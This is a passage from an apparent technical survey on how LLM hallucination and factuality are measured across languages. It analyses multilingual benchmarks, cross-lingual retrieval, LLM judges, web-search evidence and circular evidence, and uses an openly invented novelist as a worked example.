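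Another design starts from an article and asks only questions that it answers. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used this design for 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* They picked articles at random from each language's Wikipedia, keeping those with at least 2,000 characters and signs of repeated editing, and excluding any that editors had marked as unreferenced or unfinished. GPT-4 then wrote up to two questions per article, producing 51,133 questions on 25,685 articles. In a manual check of questions in five languages, the article contained the answer 98% of the time.

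Eleven open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters answered without seeing the articles. A detector based on Llama 3 8B then read each answer next to its reference and marked the tokens it considered hallucinated. The researchers corrected the count for the detector's mistakes:

$$HR=\frac{P\cdot H}{R\cdot N}\times 100$$

Here $H$ is the number of tokens the detector marks as hallucinated, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Precision, $P$, is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and recall, $R$, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks.

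The models' average hallucination rates were between 7% and 12%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. Answers were longer in languages the models were better at, so they contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but not a higher proportion.

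Much of the Hebrew figure comes from the correction. The detector found only 33% of the hallucinated Hebrew tokens in test data, so the formula multiplies the Hebrew count by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Without the correction, the rates would have been about 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi. For 25 of the languages, including these two, $P$ and $R$ come from text into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary answers, which usually lowers precision, and the drop may differ between languages. The lack of correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests.

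Starting from an article guarantees that the reference answers each question, but the reference may not cover everything else the model writes. The human labelling guidelines count a statement as hallucinated if the reference can neither confirm nor refute it, and GPT-4 inserted "unverifiable" statements as one of the error types. The references also included only the text before an article's first heading. Part of the coverage error therefore remains, because a model that answers correctly and adds a true detail from further down the page can still lose points.

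The design also leaves out questions on subjects without a decent article, which include most local subjects in small Wikipedia editions. ul Islam and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 articles per language but ended up with 186 in Hindi. They dropped Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote these languages too badly to produce test data. Any rise in hallucination in such languages would not appear in the results.

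In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) give each model the article along with the question. In their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, the correct answer appears word for word in the article, so there is no gap in coverage and the model has nothing to retrieve. Small classifiers trained on false answers that GPT-5-mini wrote then mark unsupported tokens in the models' answers. This table gives the share of answers with at least one marked token.

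| Language | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Cogito 32B | Cogito 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 26% | 27% | 18% | 19% |

The rates rise in the smaller languages for every model, and thin coverage can't be the reason. But the classifiers may be less accurate in those languages too. Thoresen and Smart report accuracy only for Danish and German, at about 90% in both, and warn that false alarms may be more common in low-resource languages. Software also tends to split words in such languages into more tokens, so each answer has more chances for a false alarm. Without human labels in Icelandic, nobody can say how much of the difference is real.

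MultiWikiQHalluA tests whether a model sticks to a text it is given, which is different from factuality. A model could do this perfectly in Icelandic while knowing hardly anything about Iceland.

### Do models hallucinate more in low-resource languages?

Chataigner and colleagues conclude that models are less factually accurate in low-resource languages. Their scores against English Wikipedia are better evidence for this than their scores against native-language Wikipedia, because thin native articles cannot lower the English-based scores. The average still falls from 71.8% in English to 47.6% in the low-resource languages. Much of this fall comes from the Aya models, which do not officially support any of these five languages, and from Qwen2 7B. Some gaps in the results for national leaders are also too wide for the reference articles to explain. GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 in Bengali and 0.57 in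 English, while GPT-4 scored 0.58 in Bengali with the same leaders and the same Wikipedia articles.

*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) found more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. This only weakly supports the claim, because the paper also treats Mandarin as a low-resource language.

However, Llama 3 70B showed no decline across languages when scored against English Wikipedia, and ul Islam and colleagues found no link between accuracy and a language's resources. Vu and colleagues' annotators, who could search the whole internet, found GPT-4 as accurate in Bengali as in Spanish. These results suggest that models are less accurate in languages they barely know, but that for stronger models much of the apparent gap between languages may come from the scoring.

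Exam questions come with answer keys, so they can be used to check comparisons between languages without a reference corpus. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and used GPT-5.5 to translate each one into English. On questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B got 38% right in the original languages and 54% in English. GPT-5.5 did better in the original languages, getting 79% right compared with 76% in English on these questions, and 78% compared with 71% on all questions.

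The strongest models of 2026 no longer seem to lose accuracy, on average, on questions in languages other than English, though smaller models still do. The average covers 91 languages, so accuracy could still be low in a few of them, and translation may have made some questions harder. Accuracy on four-option questions is also weak evidence of how much a model invents when it writes freely.

The subject of the question still makes a large difference. Romanou and colleagues separated widely documented facts about a region from facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about folk customs or minor historical figures. The four commercial models they tested were on average 14.5 points less accurate on the local facts, even in the original language. (GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.)

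A reference corpus is most likely to lack facts that appear mainly in local sources. When a benchmark adds local subjects, models make more real mistakes and the grader marks more true claims as unsupported, and both lower the score. Attributing the whole drop to the models therefore overstates how often they are wrong about these subjects.

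## Finding evidence in other languages

A fact missing from one Wikipedia edition may be in another. In the FactNet data, a little over half of the facts with any support in Wikipedia were supported in only one edition, so a grader that uses several editions has much more to check against. It can translate the claim and search English text, translate articles from other editions into English and merge them, or search all the text at once in its original languages.

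Take the claim that the invented novelist Zawadi Mlangali taught at a school in Morogoro for ten years, and suppose it is true. Her Swahili article does not mention a school, and English Wikipedia has three sentences about her novels. German Wikipedia has a longer article, because a Leipzig publisher brought out a translation of her first novel. That article says she taught at a secondary school in Morogoro from 1972 to 1982.

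### Translating the claim and searching English text

A grader that relies on English translates *Alifundisha katika shule moja ya Morogoro kwa miaka kumi* as "She taught at a school in Morogoro for ten years". Its retriever then searches English Wikipedia and finds three sentences about novels. The judge labels the claim unsupported, and would do so even with a perfect translation.

In Multi-FAct, a pipeline Shafayat and colleagues built in 2024, the response model writes a biography in, say, Swahili, and GPT-3.5 translates the whole text into English. Mistral 7B, a small open model, splits the translation into atomic claims, and the retriever looks for passages in the subject's English article. Translating before splitting gives the translator some context. The Swahili verb *alifundisha* can mean "he taught" or "she taught", so a translator given only this claim would have to guess the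 person's gender.

Two programs then check each claim. Mistral reads the retrieved passages and gives a verdict, while a second model, NPM, hides words in the claim and tests how well the article's text predicts them. Used alone, Mistral overrated biographies by 15 to 18 points out of 100, depending on the language, and NPM by 10 to 15. The combination, which in the original FActScore accepts a claim only if both programs do, came within half a point of the human scores on average. That accuracy depends on how the two lenient checks combine, which could change with other texts or a newer judge.

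To validate the pipeline, Shafayat and colleagues used the translation test described earlier, in which GPT-4 translated human-labelled English biographies into eight languages. They also repeated the test with Google Translate in place of GPT-3.5. Errors are again the human score minus the automatic score, in points, so a positive error means the pipeline scored the text too low.

| Language | Correlation with human scores | Error with GPT-3.5 | Error with Google Translate |
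|---|---|---|---|
| English, no translation | 0.84 | −1.4 | – |
| Bengali | 0.84 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| German | 0.83 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | +2.8 | +5.1 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | +2.9 | +8.8 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | −1.2 | +5.8 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| French | 0.80 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Korean | 0.80 | +0.6 | +4.5 |

The correlation was 0.84 without translation and never fell below 0.80 with it, so translation did little harm. The differences between languages are too small to rank them. The English figure comes from 44 biographies, and if the figures for the other languages come from the same 44, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.66 to 0.89. Errors on single biographies had a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points in every language, including English, so the pipeline is much better at scoring a model than at scoring one answer.

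A more serious limit is that the texts began as English biographies of people with English Wikipedia pages, and the human labels also came from English Wikipedia. Translating the texts into Korean and back didn't add any facts that only Korean sources contain. The test therefore measures the damage from translation but not the damage from missing articles. If a model wrote a provincial governor's biography in Korean from the start, it might translate just as well, but there might be no English article to check it against.

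Shafayat and colleagues also tried skipping translation and having GPT-3.5 extract claims in French and Korean. Korean speakers thought the Korean claims were quite good. But no version of NPM existed for either language, so the scores were less accurate, and Korean cost more to process because the tokenizer split it into more tokens.

### Translating articles and merging them

For Mlangali, a grader could follow the links between Wikipedia editions, collect her Swahili and German articles, translate both into English and join them into one text. The retriever could then find a sentence such as "From 1972 to 1982 she taught at a secondary school in Morogoro". A judge that can subtract 1972 from 1982 would label the claim supported. The evaluator has to translate each article only once and can reuse the translation for every model under test.

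Shafayat and colleagues experimented with translated reference articles. Merging the Spanish, French and German articles brought the average error close to zero, as did merging all the non-English ones. Merging only the Asian-language articles left an error of about 20 points, close to the result for a single European edition.

The researchers suggest that the errors may have been near zero because the merged texts were more comprehensive or because they overlapped heavily with English Wikipedia. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the human labels were also based on English Wikipedia. The result is useful because it shows that the merged editions can stand in for English Wikipedia when it has an article, but it doesn't show that they supply evidence that English Wikipedia lacks.

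An average error near zero can also hide mistakes in both directions, because each false claim the judge accepts offsets a true one it rejects. A longer reference contains more sentences that an unreliable judge could mistake for support. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that merging articles doesn't help when a person has only one brief article in a single language edition.

### Searching many languages at once

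Multilingual embedding models let a grader skip translation, because they assign similar lists of numbers to sentences with the same meaning, even when one is in Swahili and the other in German. The grader can cut articles from many Wikipedia editions into passages, compute the numbers for each passage once, and look up the passages closest to a Swahili claim. The judge then reads the Swahili claim next to any German evidence.

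In Mlangali's case, the German sentence about Morogoro is ranked against every other passage in the reference corpus, including Swahili ones about her novels. If it ranks sixth and the judge receives only five passages, the judge marks the claim unsupported even though the corpus contains the evidence.

*SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The system fetches up to five web pages per claim and splits them into chunks where the topic seems to change. At each possible cut, it compares the average embedding of the three sentences before with that of the three sentences after, smooths the differences, and cuts at the largest 5%. An embedding model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, picks the 20 closest chunks from all the pages together, and the best five go to a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to give verdicts.

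They tested it on X-FACT, a collection of fact-checks in 25 languages with seven possible verdicts. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all verdicts equally. With a Llama model as the judge, it scored 0.67 on claims similar to the training data but only 0.30 on languages absent from training. With Google's search snippets as the evidence instead, the scores were 0.40 and 0.22. Better evidence helped, but the judge's training still transferred poorly to new languages. The pages included fact-checkers' own articles, which often contain the verdict, so ordinary claims would probably be harder.

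*AfrIFact*, a 2026 dataset by Azime and colleagues, tests retrieval between languages more directly. It has about 18,000 claims in English, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Its health documents exist in all eleven languages, so researchers can search for the same facts first in one language and then in all eleven together. The table gives nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, averaged over claims in the ten African languages.

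| Embedding model | Searching only the claim's language | Searching all languages, counting only the copy in the claim's language | Searching all languages, counting every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.424 | 0.423 | 0.114 |
| AfriE5-Large-instruct | 0.417 | 0.319 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.318 | 0.299 | 0.117 |

Azime and colleagues conclude from the steep fall in the last column that even the best embedding models cannot retrieve across languages. English claims hardly did better there, with scores of 0.21 to 0.30 for the same three models. But some of the fall comes from the measure. Each document has eleven copies, so a perfect score requires ten of them to fill the first ten places. A retriever that always ranked the copy in the claim's language first and found no others would score just

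$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}}\approx 0.22$$

A factuality grader needs only one copy, so the last column understates how useful these retrievers would be. By the same arithmetic, copies in the claim's language can contribute at most 0.22 times the value in the middle column to a model's score. That is about 0.07 for AfriE5, a model adapted to African languages, so at least two thirds of its 0.223 comes from copies in other languages. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, copies in the claim's language could account for up to four fifths of the score.

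When only the copy in the claim's language counted as correct, AfriE5's score fell from 0.417 to 0.319 after documents in other languages were added to the collection, presumably because it ranked irrelevant documents in those languages too high. It found copies nearly as well for Swahili claims (0.287) as for English ones (0.299), but did much worse for Wolof (0.174) and Yoruba (0.172).

For the claims based on native Wikipedia and news articles, the model that did best in African languages when searching the full collection averaged 0.532 in those languages, compared with 0.735 in English. Neither these claims nor the health claims include any whose only evidence is in a different language, which is the case that matters most to a grader.

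A larger pool can also cancel its own benefit. In the earlier worked example for a poorly covered language, coverage was 0.5 and sensitivity was 0.42. Suppose that adding other languages raises coverage to 0.7, but the retriever now finds 60% of the available evidence instead of 80%, and the judge, reading foreign text, accepts 85% of true claims on that evidence instead of 90%. If it still accepts 10% without evidence, then

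$$se=0.7\times0.6\times0.85+(1-0.42)\times0.1\approx0.42$$

The grader has gained 20 points of coverage and confirms no more true claims than before.

### Retrievers that prefer certain languages

Researchers have studied such losses mostly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers a question after reading retrieved documents. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) introduced MLRS, which measures how far foreign passages move in the ranking when they are translated into the language of the query. If a passage rises after translation, the retriever had ranked it lower because of its language. The retrievers tested strongly favored passages in widely used languages and in the language of the query.

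Rerankers, which re-sort a retriever's first results, behave similarly. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), about 60% of the documents BGE-Reranker selected were in English or the query's language. Mlangali's German article would be at a disadvantage because it is in neither English nor Swahili, the language of the claim.

A high share of English results doesn't prove bias, however, because the answers may mostly be in English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*. They used about 2,700 questions that professionals had translated from English, and searched Wikipedia in English and in the user's language. English Wikipedia contained 73% of the passages marked as correct evidence, while none of six other editions contained more than 1.4%.

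Translating the questions into English improved retrieval. The share of questions with a correct passage among the first 50 retrieved rose from 13% to 24% for Arabic, from 16% to 25% for Korean and from 22% to 26% for German. The benchmark's design partly guarantees this result, because its evidence labels come from an English dataset and a Korean passage with the same answer probably didn't count as correct.

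Park and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much of each retriever's MLRS score was predictable from the size of each edition, the location of the evidence and the number of questions tied to a region, and treated the remainder as real preference. This adjustment made the measured preference for English much weaker, and they conclude that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the query's language. Their averages only partly support this conclusion, because the query's language scored highest only for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries. English still scored highest for French, Italian and Spanish queries, and Japanese came slightly ahead for Korean ones.

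A retriever's preference for passages in the claim's language is the more troublesome finding for a grader. The grader searches other editions because the one in the claim's language lacks the fact, but a retriever with this preference still fills the results with passages in that language. One way around this is to search each language separately and give the judge the best few passages from each, though the judge then has more text to read.

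Language models can show a similar preference when they use the evidence. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models answering English questions often cited irrelevant English documents over relevant ones in other languages. The bias was stronger against languages with fewer resources. The non-English documents were machine translations of English ones, so differences in content could not explain the bias. A judge that receives an English claim with mixed-language passages might give too much weight to the English ones.

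### Judges that read the original text

AfrIFact also tests whether models can read a document in an African language and label a claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Without worked examples, the small open models did badly, but GPT-5.2, the strongest judge on the dataset, did not. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 27B, the open model with the highest average across the African languages. Both had the full document and no examples.

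| Language | Health, GPT-5.2 | Health, Gemma 3 27B | Culture and news, GPT-5.2 | Culture and news, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 80 | 98 | 67 |
| Amharic | 87 | 72 | 84 | 60 |
| Hausa | 83 | 68 | 82 | 68 |
| Igbo | 84 | 64 | 85 | 59 |
| Oromo | 83 | 60 | 87 | 60 |
| Shona | 85 | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| Swahili | 85 | 74 | 71 | 65 |
| Twi | 79 | 44 | 92 | 51 |
| Wolof | 77 | 45 | 71 | 44 |
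| Yoruba | 82 | 45 | 81 | 54 |
| Zulu | 81 | 65 | 69 | 63 |

The health claims are the same in every language, so those two columns allow a fair comparison across languages. GPT-5.2 scores 1 point lower in Amharic and 11 points lower in Wolof than in English, while Gemma scores about 35 points lower in Twi, Wolof and Yoruba. The culture and news claims differ between languages, and their difficulty probably does too. These accuracies somewhat understate how well the models would do with only two labels, because confusing "refuted" with "not enough information" would not change a two-label score.

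Marking the relevant sentences lowered GPT-5.2's average across African languages from 83% to 79% on health claims but raised it from 80% to 82% on culture and news. Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned AfriqueQwen-14B. With the relevant sentences marked, the best fine-tuned version reached 60% on health claims, below the 77% that the original model reached with three worked examples. An evaluator with a small budget should probably try worked examples before fine-tuning.

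Large open models look less capable in other tests. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-235B decide whether summaries were faithful to news articles in the same language. The model's balanced accuracy was 78% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 55% in Amharic; guessing would give 50%.

They improved most of these figures by having the judge score each summary on a list of specific questions. A small network, trained only on English examples, then turned the scores into a verdict. Accuracy rose to 86% in Spanish, 79% in Swahili and 65% in Amharic, but fell from 70% to 68% in Burmese. So training data in the target language is not always necessary, though the gap between Spanish and Amharic remained above 20 points.

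In all of these tests, the claim and the document share a language. Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) mixed languages in *XRAG*, a benchmark of questions about news from June to November 2024. To answer a German question, for example, a model needs one fact from a German article and another from an English one, and it also receives six articles that don't help. *XRAG* has 300 such questions for each of German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The researchers compared the results with those from an all-English version, for which they machine-translated the non-English articles.

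GPT-4o answered 57.6% of the mixed-language questions correctly and 61.6% of the English ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost about 4 points, and Mistral Large, Command R+ and Nova Pro lost 7 or 8. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues translated one part at a time for GPT-4o. Translating the questions into English raised its accuracy to 58.3%, and translating the useful articles as well raised it to 61.2%. Most of the loss therefore came from combining evidence in two languages.

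Checking a claim against a single passage is easier than answering these questions, and the models date from 2024, so the loss may be smaller for a current judge. A grader could also search in the original languages and translate only the few passages it retrieves. That is far less text to translate than whole articles, but when Vu and colleagues tried it in Bengali, agreement with human annotators did not improve.

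### Names, translation errors and contradictions

The Russian composer Чайковский is correctly spelled Tchaikovsky in English and Tschaikowski in German. Less famous people may have no settled spelling outside their own script, and a translation program may invent one or translate a surname that is also an ordinary word. A keyword search for the resulting name finds nothing or, worse, the wrong person. Multi-FAct avoids much of this problem because it starts from a known English article and doesn't have to search for the person.

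Park and colleagues note that native names and titles help a retriever find local documents, so a query containing only an English translation leaves out useful search terms. Their method, DELTA, combines the original wording and its translation in one query and repeats the parts that should carry more weight. They report that it outperformed translating everything into English. For Mlangali, a search could combine the English claim with her name as the Swahili answer spells it.

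Translation errors inside the text are harder to notice. Shafayat and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 over Google Translate because Google Translate did not keep a person's gender consistent through a biography, which could turn a true claim about a woman into a false one about a man. Errors in the evidence can do as much damage. Shah altered details in the sentences most relevant to each claim, as a translation program might by accident. With 40% of those sentences altered, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on English claims fell from 80% to 22%. When Shah deleted the sentences instead, accuracy fell to 56%. Fact-checkers had not confirmed the claims in that test, so the figures show how easily wrong evidence misleads a small judge but do not directly measure the share of true claims it would reject.

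Merged editions can also contradict each other, which breaks FActScore's assumption that the reference is consistent. Mlangali's first novel came out in 1981, the date in her Swahili article, but the chatbot wrote 1979. If the German article also had 1979, the verdict would depend on which passage ranked higher and on what the judge did if it received both. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge not accounting for such conflicts, and none of the retrieval studies here measures how often they occur.

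Accepting a claim if any Wikipedia edition supports it lets more true claims through, but also more false ones. If each of eight editions independently had a 2% chance of containing a given error, the chance that at least one did would be 15%. Requiring two editions to agree would remove many of those errors, but also every fact that only one edition contains. Agreement is also weak evidence when one article is a translation of the other. It seems better to keep conflicting claims separate and have a person review them, which is feasible if there are few.

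### How much the other language adds

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues give some of the best evidence on real questions. They took queries that people in Germany, Japan and Spain had sent to chatbots in their own languages and searched Google for each one twice, once in the original language on the country's own Google site and once in English translation from the United States. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether the results contained enough information for a satisfactory answer. The table gives the percentage of queries whose results did.

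| Search results used | Germany | Japan | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-language only | 59.8 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| English only | 56.3 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Both together | 71.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |

Adding English results to native ones helped with another 7 to 12% of queries. Adding native results to English ones gained 15 points in Germany, 24 in Japan and 21 in Spain. A grader that translates everything into English would miss this larger gain. The rules gave the native results some advantage, since a question about tax from Germany needed an answer about German tax law. But users presumably want that, and a grader needs the same kind of local detail.

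These are questions rather than claims. The appendix omits their number, and no person appears to have checked Claude's verdicts. German, Japanese and Spanish are also among the best-documented languages on the web. For Swahili or Bengali, native results would probably suffice less often and English results would add more, but there are no comparable figures here. Even with both sets of results, 29 to 32% of the queries lacked a satisfactory answer.

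Park and colleagues looked for questions that could be answered only from a local Wikipedia. Among questions tied to a region, they put the share at 25% for Russian, 22% for French, 21% for Arabic, 13% for Korean and 7% for Chinese. These percentages match simple fractions such as 1/4, 5/23 and 1/15, so the samples may have been tiny. The questions were also originally in English, which makes purely local subjects rare. The figures suggest mainly that such questions exist, even in a benchmark built around English.

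Cross-lingual retrieval can therefore fill a gap in the native edition when the missing fact has been published in another language that the grader searches. It raises coverage most for internationally known people, whose lives several large editions describe at length. For people known mainly in one country, English is often a weaker reference, as Vu and colleagues found even for Bengali. If Mlangali had no German article, and her years in Morogoro were recorded only in a Swahili school history on paper, all three methods would leave the claim unsupported.

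## Widening the reference with more passages, web search and the judge's own knowledge

When no Wikipedia edition confirms a true claim, a grader can show the judge more of the article, search the web, or let a language model supply the fact from memory. In 2024, Vu and colleagues tried all three on the 32 biographies per language that their annotators had also checked against the internet. They had Gemini Pro 1.0 judge every claim, preferring it to GPT-4 because it relied more on the evidence and less on its own knowledge.

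### Three remedies on the same biographies

In the baseline, Gemini received the eight best-matching passages from the subject's native Wikipedia article. The first remedy raised this to 20. Since the average article had only 13 to 16 passages, Gemini often received the whole page. The second remedy let Gemini write its own Google queries for each claim and judge the claim from the results. In the third, GPT-4 turned each claim into a question and wrote background text to answer it. Gemini read this text alongside the Wikipedia passages, although nobody had checked it for errors.

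The table gives accuracy, the percentage of claims on which Gemini's label matched the annotators' internet-based label.

| Evidence for the judge | Gemini's biographies: Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | GPT-4's biographies: Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages | 74.3 | 77.9 | 60.6 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 55.1 |
| 20 passages | 77.3 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 65.7 |
| Google search | 83.2 | 80.3 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
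| GPT-4's background text | 84.6 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 71.1 |

Google search helped most in Bengali, where it raised accuracy on Gemini's claims from 60.6% to 86.8%. Text generated by GPT-4 did slightly better than search in Spanish but much worse in Bengali.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most of the claims were true. A judge that accepted every claim would have scored 82.0% on Gemini's Bengali claims, and only Google search beat that. On GPT-4's Spanish and Bengali claims, such a judge would have scored over 97%, which no remedy matched. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, so this table gives both, in that order, for Gemini's biographies, calculated from the published error rates.

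| Evidence for the judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages | 73% / 82% | 75% / 85% | 53% / 97% |
| 20 passages | 77% / 80% | 79% / 82% | 63% / 96% |
| Google search | 89% / 55% | 88% / 63% | 88% / 81% |
| GPT-4's background text | 88% / 67% | 84% / 82% | 71% / 93% |

With Google search, the judge accepted 88% or 89% of true claims in all three languages, so the large gap in sensitivity between Spanish and Bengali disappeared. But it also accepted more false claims. The false claims it accepted rose from 4.4% to 11.5% of all claims in Arabic, from 3.0% to 7.7% in Spanish and from 0.6% to 3.4% in Bengali. In Spanish, the judge with search accepted almost half of the false claims.

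Search also corrected a reversed ranking. Gemini was about 13 points more accurate in Bengali than in Arabic by the internet labels, but the baseline put Bengali 13 points lower. With search, the scores were 75.6% for Bengali and 72.3% for Arabic, so the order was right but the gap was too small. The Arabic score was slightly too high because the judge wrongly accepted more claims than it wrongly rejected.

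Comparisons between models in the same language benefited less. The factor by which a pipeline shrinks real differences between models is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Search raised this factor from 0.49 to 0.69 in Bengali but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.44 in Spanish. GPT-4's real lead over Gemini in Spanish was 14 points, but the measured lead was 9.5 points with eight passages and 8.8 with search, even though search brought both models' scores closer to the truth.

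The test somewhat favours search, because the annotators' labels also came from the internet. An error on a popular web page could mislead both the annotator and the judge, and their labels would still agree. But such errors can hardly explain a gain of 26 points in Bengali.

### Why a larger pool lets in more false claims

When the judge was given 20 passages instead of eight, it accepted few additional false claims, at most one in every hundred claims checked, probably because the added text came from the same article. Web results are more varied and include pages about other people with the same name, outdated pages and pages that were wrong from the start.

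A query built from the claim also favours text that resembles it, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a grader searches for the claim that Zawadi Mlangali's first novel came out in 1979. Her Swahili article gives the correct year, 1981, but the search may rank a bookseller's page higher because it wrongly says 1979, or may find another author's novel from that year. One such page is enough for the judge to accept the claim.

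Irrelevant text seems to do less harm than text that is nearly right. Shah, who tested small judges on published fact-checks, also replaced 40% of the sentences in the evidence with random ones in the same language. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on German claims fell from 70.5% to 66.8%. When Shah instead altered details in 40% of the most relevant sentences, it fell to 30.5%. Only the verdict "refuted" earned credit in this test, so part of each drop may not affect a two-label score.

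### How web search differs between languages

The language of a query largely determines which pages a search engine returns. A Swahili query mostly finds Swahili pages, and there may be few of them. Search services also let a program set a country, which changes the results for the same words. With Germany as the country, a search for *Tanga*, Mlangali's birthplace, may return clothing shops, because the word also means a skimpy undergarment in German. Local subjects can also be hard to find when a famous person with a similar name fills the first page of results. A web-based score is therefore hard to reproduce unless the evaluator records the query language and country setting and saves the results.

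Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, measured how much search engines return in six languages. They took 125 clinical cases from Spanish medical exams, each available in all six languages, and used Llama 3.3 70B to write ten queries per case. They sent the queries to Google and to a search tool from the AI company Cohere.

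| Language | Google: documents per query | Google: queries with no result | Cohere: documents per query | Cohere: queries with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.2 | 0% | 4.1 | 1.4% |
| Spanish | 9.3 | 0% | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| Italian | 9.3 | 0.1% | 3.9 | 2.3% |
| French | 9.3 | 0% | 3.9 | 1.9% |
| Basque | 2.5 | 54.8% | 2.4 | 17.7% |
| Kazakh | 4.2 | 31.4% | 2.6 | 22.1% |

Google returned nothing for more than half of the Basque queries, although the questions were about ordinary medicine. A strict judge would have had to mark every claim whose search came back empty as unsupported. The choice of search tool also matters, because Google returned nothing for three times as many Basque queries as Cohere did. Some of the searches could have failed because the machine-written queries were awkward, as well as because there are too few Basque pages.

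The researchers then gave the documents to nine language models, which answered the exam questions. Without documents, the models averaged 55.6% in Basque and 54.4% in Kazakh. Google results in the same language raised accuracy only to 58.3% and 56.1%. Cohere's Kazakh results lowered it to 48.2%, based on the individual scores (the published average of 40.4% doesn't match them). English results raised it to about 68% in Basque and about 67% in Kazakh, and combining them with same-language results raised it further.

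*UrduFactCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system for Urdu, switches between languages for this reason. If it finds too little evidence in Urdu, it translates the query into English, searches again and translates the evidence back. This works for subjects that English-language sites also cover, but it will often fail for a Pakistani subject with no English coverage. The second translation also adds to the risk of changing the evidence's meaning.

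Searching in several languages can find new material even in English fact-checking. In *PASS-FC* (2025), the queries in other languages were at least 90% similar in meaning to the original queries, but the retrieved documents were all less than 86% similar. The system mostly chose Spanish, Chinese and French, so this is evidence about widely used languages. The new documents also aren't necessarily correct.

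### Copies and circular evidence

Counting the pages that support a claim can make weak evidence look strong, because many websites copy Wikipedia, sometimes without naming it. If the Bengali article on a footballer has the wrong birth year and four sites have copied it, a search returns five pages with the same mistake. A rule that requires two sources would not help unless the grader could recognise copies, which is especially hard when they are translated.

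Wikipedia's share of the results also seems to depend on the subject and language. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that it supplied 11.2% of the documents in English but less than 0.03% in the other languages. The second figure is so low that the count may have missed other Wikipedia editions. The count also leaves out unlabelled copies of Wikipedia text.

Evidence becomes circular when a chatbot's answer, or a similar one, ends up in the reference used to check it. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about Mlangali's life and publishes the reply, including the wrong date of 1979, on a page about African writers. A year later, a new version of the chatbot makes the same mistake. The grader searches for the claim, finds the page and labels the claim supported.

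Hundreds of better pages can outweigh a false page about a famous writer, but a false page about Mlangali could be the only one. Languages with little human-written text online are at greater risk for the same reason, and machine-written articles have already damaged some small Wikipedia editions. A grader can reduce the risk by using only pages published before a certain date, though that also excludes new evidence. None of these studies counted how often machine-written pages caused a false claim to pass.

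Using background text written by GPT-4 to check GPT-4's own biographies is a small, deliberate case of circular evidence. In Spanish, Gemini accepted 79% of the false claims in those biographies with GPT-4's text and 59% with Google search. For false claims in Gemini's own biographies, it accepted 33% with GPT-4's text and 45% with search. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 repeated its own mistakes, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4's Spanish biographies contained few false claims, and in Arabic and Bengali, Gemini accepted more of the false claims in GPT-4's biographies with search than with GPT-4's text.

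### The judge's memory as a hidden reference

A judge can also supply missing facts from its training without being asked, which makes that knowledge a second reference corpus that nobody can inspect. Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases in which GPT-4, as the judge, disagreed with annotators who had used one native article. They attributed 132 of these disagreements (73%) to GPT-4 departing from the evidence.

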